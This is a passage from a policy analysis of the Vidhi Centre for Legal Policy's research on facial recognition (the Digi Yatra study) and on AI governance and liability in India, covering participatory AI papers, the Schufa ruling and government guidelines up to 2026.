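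The study classifies Digi Yatra as a 1:1, non-security use. Its second part tests the scheme against seven principles that NITI Aayog published in 2021, with research help from ALTR.

| Principle | What it requires of an AI system | Safeguard the study found in Digi Yatra |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability | It works as intended and has built-in protections | An international standard for face images |
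| Equality | It treats people in similar circumstances alike | Manual checks, and special handling for disabled and older passengers |
| Inclusivity and non-discrimination | It does not exclude people because of religion, caste, sex and so on | Algorithm tests on 11,157 images of 1,000 people, some in disguise |
| Privacy and security | Only authorised people see personal data, for specified purposes | Credentials kept on the phone, and deletion after 24 hours |
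| Transparency | Outsiders can audit and examine it | Provision for audits by "independent teams" |
| Accountability | The public can tell who answers for any harm | An electronic channel for complaints about airlines or travel agents |
| Protection and reinforcement of positive human values | It respects constitutional rights and avoids harmful profiling | None listed |

Vidhi based its review mainly on the scheme's written policy, so it could check whether the policy included a safeguard but not whether airports applied it. According to the study, nobody had yet assessed in depth the results at the first three airports, Delhi, Varanasi and Bengaluru.

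The study objected to letting a "head of the family" consent for a spouse or dependent parents, who are adults and can decide for themselves. It recommended giving passengers a clear notice, preferably in English and at least one local language. The policy also allowed companies such as cab operators to receive passengers' data with consent. Vidhi wanted this sharing to be off by default and passengers to be able to withdraw consent later.

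The policy said that airports would delete facial data 24 hours after departure. Vidhi found a clause that let the system change this setting for security reasons "on a need basis", and another that allowed data sharing with any security or government agency. This is the study's most useful finding, because the two clauses could give the police access to data collected for travellers' convenience. Vidhi recommended a fixed retention period for each type of data, written limits on the security exceptions, and sharing rules that met the Supreme Court's privacy test.

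Vidhi wanted the definition of "independent teams" to allow for auditors from outside government. It said the teams should examine the algorithm and training data before launch and at regular intervals, and operators should publish error rates for different groups. The study cites an audit of four commercial systems on Indian electoral rolls, which found average error rates of 0.5% for men and 3% for women.

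Vidhi described a "many hands problem": when one company designs the software, another trains it and an airport runs it, each can blame the others for errors. It recommended public contracts that state the vendor's responsibilities for errors and bias, and licences that require any company receiving passengers' data to protect it. It also said that the rules for facial recognition generally should set out who is liable and to what extent, but did not decide this itself. For example, the study does not settle who should pay if a faulty gate makes someone miss a flight: the airport, the vendor or the Digi Yatra Foundation, the non-profit company behind the scheme.

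Passengers should have somewhere to complain and somewhere to appeal. For public uses of facial recognition more widely, Vidhi suggested an ombudsman, with serious cases going on to a constitutional court, and noted that some people would need compensation. An ombudsman would help people whose losses are too small to justify the cost of a lawsuit.

### What the commission left out

NITI Aayog had helped to create Digi Yatra, the project it was paying to have reviewed. It had set up an expert committee to guide the project's development and had run a competition to find a start-up to build it. The review assessed the project against NITI Aayog's own principles.

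In a disclaimer, NITI Aayog also says that it does not confirm the accuracy of the data or method, and that responsibility for the findings "completely rests with" Vidhi. It had used the same words in a "white paper" version in 2023. Such disclaimers are common in funded research, but this one fits poorly with Roy's description of the study as a blueprint, which no airport or ministry had to follow.

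The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group in New Delhi, objected that the study neglected police use. This is largely fair. The study warns that police searches carry greater risks, and an annex lists several police systems, but it applies the seven principles in detail only to Digi Yatra, where people can opt out and a mistake usually just delays them. Its introduction says that facial recognition should be voluntary, a condition that hardly any police surveillance could meet, yet the study does not call for the police to stop using it. It also allows them some secrecy for urgent surveillance.

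Vidhi had made the case against police use in 2021. The study cites Vipra's Delhi paper in a footnote but does not repeat her call for a halt, mostly because NITI Aayog had commissioned a study of airports. Still, the work published under a government body's name addressed an easier case than policing.

The research paper was also out of date when it appeared in April 2024. It still referred to a "prospective" data protection law, eight months after Parliament had passed the DPDP Act. It described Digi Yatra as running at three airports, and the scheme has since spread to many more. Most of the Act's duties are not yet in force, so Digi Yatra passengers in 2026 still rely mainly on the 2011 data security rules that Vidhi's study described.

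## AI regulation, liability and government consultations, 2019 to 2026

The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy has written much less about regulating AI in general than about particular uses of it. It has tagged only four posts on its website "Artificial Intelligence", dated from February 2019 to February 2021. The two from spring 2020 concern tax assessment and court data, while the 2019 and 2021 posts are about AI in general. Since then Vidhi has published a blog post by a former intern and two research papers with a university centre, and Sengupta has written about AI in his newspaper column.

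### Bias and borrowed principles

Chatterjee and Ravindran (2019), both then at Vidhi, argued in the Indian Express article *There is need for a legal, organisational framework to regulate bias* that India had no adequate law for dealing with biased algorithms. They explained that machine learning systems copy the patterns in their training data, including unfair ones. If police have recorded more crime in poor areas, software that predicts crime may send them back there, and the resulting arrests strengthen the pattern. A hiring algorithm might likewise favour an upper-caste Hindu man over an equally qualified woman.

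They called existing law "glaringly inadequate" because constitutional and administrative law was not designed to assess decisions by machines. The Srikrishna committee's draft bill, which Vidhi had helped to write, would have let people confirm that an organisation held their data and see that data, but it included no right to an explanation of an algorithm's decision. The DPDP Act doesn't include that right either.

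In *AI for AI*, a February 2021 blog post for the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, Jauhar and Abhishek Gupta were concerned that India was taking its ideas about AI ethics largely from Europe and North America. They accepted principles such as fairness and transparency, but said Indians still had to work out what these meant in a country with large differences in language, wealth and access to technology. For example, they said officials in New Delhi should not make policy for the north-eastern state of Nagaland without knowing how people live there. Jauhar and Gupta wanted central and state governments to support Indian research on these questions.

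The post, which its two writers marked as personal opinion, makes a case for research more than for any particular regulation. It does not offer an Indian definition of fairness. The writers also wanted India to stay aligned with its main trading partners, which limits how different India's rules could be.

### The participatory AI papers

Vidhi's main institutional research on AI in general is a pair of papers from July 2024, written with the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at IIT Madras. The Lal Family Foundation funded Vidhi's research for them. The papers describe Jauhar as a former staff member, so he had left Vidhi by then, earlier than its staff lists alone suggest.

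*Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem that people affected by an AI system rarely have a say in it. When the Delhi government decided on its own to put surveillance systems in classrooms, parents and teachers resisted and the dispute reached the High Court. Some Indian laws already require more participation. The 2013 land acquisition law, for example, requires the consent of 80% of affected families before the state takes land for a private company's public-purpose project.

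Their method is called a "decision sieve". Developers would repeat it for each important decision about a system:

1. **Identify the stakeholders.** There are four criteria: power to impose one's will, legitimacy in the eyes of others, urgency, and exposure to harm. Anyone who meets at least two is an important stakeholder.
2. **Choose whom to involve at this stage.** Urgent claims come first, then expertise, and power comes last. Usually the public would take part at the start, when developers decide whether a problem needs AI at all, and again once the system is in use. Technical experts would do most of the work in between.
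3. **Explain the decision.** Most users can't do much with a technical accuracy score, so developers have to put the choice in terms that each group can understand.
4. **Combine the responses.** Participants can vote, or developers can sort their comments into points to act on.
5. **Pass the result on** to the people making the next decision.

Some commenters on a draft objected to the second step, saying that nobody can know in advance when a participant will have something useful to say. Jauhar and colleagues replied that the stages were only guidance. Non-experts could join the technical stage if, for instance, they had urgent information about how developers were preparing the data, since much of the bias enters there.

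A bigger weakness is that developers stay in control. They choose the stakeholders, weight the votes and sort the comments, and may even consult people after deciding. Jauhar and colleagues recognise that this could lead to token participation and suggest that legislation could define who counts as a stakeholder, which would help. The two-criteria test is also a problem, because someone who faces serious harm but has no power, recognised standing or urgent claim meets only one.

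A second paper with the same main title, *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (Parthasarathy, Ravindran and colleagues, 2024), applied the sieve to two cases. The first was police use of facial recognition. Lawmakers, civil society groups and affected communities would discuss whether the police needed the technology. Police, the supplier and civil society would then agree on the training data, and further rounds would settle what counts as a match. The paper points out that Delhi Police's 80% match threshold could mean very different things in different products, because no regulator sets a standard.

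Parthasarathy and colleagues would give some opinions more weight than others, depending on the question. Civil society might have more influence on questions about surveillance, while judges and police might have more say in whether a match is valid evidence. Giving the police extra influence over that second question seems unwise, since they have an obvious interest in the answer.

The second case was large language models in hospitals. Patients, doctors and developers would decide together whether a model should write discharge summaries, and funders might join later. Because these models sometimes invent facts, the paper would limit them to administrative work, clinical documents that staff can check, and diagnosis in which a doctor has the final say. It counts insurance coding (turning a diagnosis into a standard code for a claim) as administrative. But it says coding mistakes already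 cause "huge losses", and a wrong code could leave a patient with a bill the insurer should have paid.

Nobody tested the sieve on a real system, and Parthasarathy and colleagues acknowledge that their demonstration is conceptual. At one point, however, they write that participation has "now mitigated" the problems of police facial recognition. They are more careful in their conclusion, where they concede that a well-run system can still misidentify people and that consulting people does not settle whether anyone needed the system.

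The paper's most useful idea for liability is a log of who made which choices, because an injured person often has no way to find that out.

### The Schufa ruling and MeitY's advisories

*One Year on from Schufa and MEITY*, a 2025 post by Perkin on Vidhi's blog, discusses a German case about a refused loan. Perkin interned at Vidhi in 2024, and the post carries a disclaimer that his views may not be Vidhi's.

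A bank had rejected a woman's application because of a score from Schufa, Germany's largest credit rating agency, and Schufa would not show her the algorithm behind it. It was unclear whether the law on automated decisions covered Schufa, since it only supplied the score and the bank made the final decision.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the scoring itself could be an automated decision under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation. Article 22 covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Schufa's score qualified because a bad one nearly always led the bank to refuse. People in the woman's position can therefore ask for human intervention, give their views and contest the decision.

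Perkin compared the ruling with two advisories that MeitY issued in March 2024. In the first, MeitY told companies to get government approval before testing AI models on users in India. It replaced that advisory two weeks later, after the industry protested. In the new version, it asked companies to warn users about unreliable models and to put permanent marks on synthetic content such as deepfakes. Companies that did not comply could lose their protection from liability for what users post.

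Perkin thought the court and MeitY had treated all AI alike and left it unclear which company was liable. He preferred regulation only for high-risk uses or gaps in existing law, and cited Singapore's use of non-binding guidance.

Perkin's criticism works better against MeitY. Article 22 covers only decisions with serious effects, so it already distinguishes between high and low risks. The court also faced a real gap, in which the bank could blame the score and Schufa could blame the bank. Perkin calls the resulting duties an unnecessary burden but does not explain how else the woman could have challenged the score.

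### The same refusal in India

If an Indian bank's AI system confused an applicant with a defaulter of the same name and refused her a home loan, she would have to rely on laws written for other purposes. Indian law has no equivalent of Article 22 of the GDPR, and nobody has a general right to a loan.

| Whom she could pursue | Legal route | What she would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| The bank | Complaint under the Consumer Protection Act, 2019 | She was a paying consumer, perhaps because of a processing fee, and the service was deficient |
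| The bank, if state-owned | Petition to a High Court under the Constitution | The refusal was arbitrary or discriminatory |
| The bank, as a user of her data | Complaint under the DPDP Act, once the relevant duties take effect in May 2027 | The bank failed to ensure that the data behind its decision was accurate |
| The credit bureau, if its record is wrong | Correction under the Credit Information Companies (Regulation) Act, 2005 | The record is inaccurate |
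| The software developer | Negligence claim in a civil court | The developer owed her a duty of care, was careless and caused her loss |

The developer is the hardest party to sue. It has no contract with the person harmed, and courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses. The Consumer Protection Act lets people sue the makers of defective products, but its definition of harm excludes economic loss, and it is unclear whether software counts as a product.

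Winning against the bank might not get her much either. The Data Protection Board can fine the bank under the DPDP Act, but the money goes to the government. A High Court would be more likely to tell a state-owned bank to reconsider than to order it to lend.

She would also have to prove that the mistake caused the refusal. The bank could say it would have turned her down anyway because of her income or other debts. To answer that, she would need to know what data the system used, what score it gave her, what score the bank required and whether an employee reviewed the result. The Reserve Bank of India, the banking regulator, requires banks to give their main reasons for a refusal in writing, but she could not learn from "low credit score" that the system had mixed up two people.

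She can prove a mistaken identity fairly easily once she sees the record. If the system had instead learned to mark down everyone from her neighbourhood, her own file might look accurate. To prove that, she would need information about other applicants, which the bank would have good reason to keep confidential.

### What Vidhi has proposed on liability

Vidhi's published work proposes no general rule for who should pay for an AI system's mistakes. Its most specific proposals on liability are about facial recognition. In 2021 Jauhar and Vipra called for liability rules for companies that supply the police, and the Digi Yatra study recommended contracts that set out each vendor's responsibilities.

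Such contracts would help the bank in the loan case more than the applicant. They could settle whether the developer must reimburse the bank, but she is not a party to them and may never see them. The log that Parthasarathy and colleagues suggest would be more useful to her if a court or regulator could make the bank produce it.

Jauhar and colleagues described liability standards for actual harm as one of two key parts of AI governance, alongside continuous oversight with a way to handle complaints. They did not say what the liability standard should be, such as whether the law should make a bank compensate a harmed applicant first and then recover the money from the developer, or presume the bank was at fault if it had kept no records.

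Perkin preferred models that divide liability according to each company's part in developing a system. He gave Singapore and, to a lesser degree, the EU's AI Act as examples, but did not work out how such a division would apply in India. The disclaimer means that this preference is not Vidhi's position.

### From voluntary guidelines towards a law

The government avoided a general AI law for most of this period. In April 2023, it said it was not considering one (Mohanty and Sahu, *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, 2024). A blueprint for a new Digital India Act discussed high-risk AI, but the government's next significant step was a pair of advisories in March 2024.

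MeitY published a draft report on AI governance for comment in January 2025. In *AI regulation report*, a column for the newspaper *Mint*, Matthan (2025) noted that the draft favoured light supervision. He found most of its recommendations uncontroversial, but thought the reasoning behind them would hold back India's AI industry. Matthan is one of Vidhi's patrons, but he was giving his own views.

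The India AI Governance Guidelines followed in November 2025. They rely mainly on existing laws. In them, MeitY proposed that liability should depend on a company's role, the level of risk and how much care the company took. This proposal is more specific than anything Vidhi has published on liability for AI in general, but the guidelines are voluntary, so they cannot give a rejected loan applicant, for example, a new right to sue.

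The one personal link between the Guidelines and Vidhi's research is Balaraman Ravindran, who heads CeRAI, co-wrote both participatory AI papers and chaired the committee that drafted the Guidelines. He could have introduced Vidhi's ideas to the committee, but his role does not show that the committee used them. Ravindran is a computer scientist with plenty of other work on responsible AI.

In March 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a comprehensive AI law. That month the government's magazine, New India Samachar, was still emphasising existing statutes. Its *Laws to Mitigate the Risks of AI* (2026) presented the Information Technology Act of 2000 and the new criminal code of 2023 as answers to problems such as misinformation.

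The government later said that a law might be needed. In an August opinion article, *India's AI Reckoning*, Jain and Tiwari (2026) welcomed the change and attributed it to American restrictions on advanced models and worrying UN findings on safety standards. They wanted a comprehensive law that would protect workers and make India less vulnerable to foreign pressure. No such bill appears to have reached Parliament by early December 2026.

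### Vidhi's part in the debate

Sengupta's contribution in 2026 has been mostly about sovereignty. His *Telegraph* column of 18 February, "New Colonialists", is by his description about preserving "sovereignty and autonomy in the AI age". Two days later he moderated a panel on data sovereignty at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion Data Sovereignty India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Sengupta told the panel that the key question was "who gets to make the rules", although people usually discussed where data was stored. Sunil Gupta of the data centre company Yotta argued that India needed computing infrastructure within its borders and under its control. He described moving Bhashini, the government's AI language platform, from large cloud companies to Yotta's infrastructure, while still using technology from the American chipmaker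 Nvidia. Sengupta thought sovereignty in computing was desirable and perhaps possible, but called it a "pipe dream" to think any country could do everything itself.

His concern about who makes the rules resembles Jauhar and Gupta's 2021 argument. But the panel spent much of its time on infrastructure. Two of its three speakers build data centres and would gain from a policy of keeping computing in India. Local data centres would make it easier for Indian authorities to enforce rules, but would not help a loan applicant find out why a bank had rejected her.

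Other groups' submissions to the government's AI consultations are public, but no public submission by Vidhi on the January 2025 draft has been found. There is also no public record of Vidhi drafting the Guidelines or giving evidence to the parliamentary committee.

Vidhi may still have given advice. Sengupta's CV mentions no work on an AI law, but it lists only seven of his several hundred assignments. Pareek's profile names none of the AI texts she has helped draft. Ministries can also commission advice without announcing it, as the Ministry of Home Affairs did with Vidhi in the 2010s.

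If Vidhi did advise privately on the Guidelines or a possible law, that would be somewhat inconsistent with its own research. Jauhar and colleagues complained in 2024 that Indian consultations on AI mostly reached industry, officials and a few researchers, and wanted the government to hear from people outside those groups.
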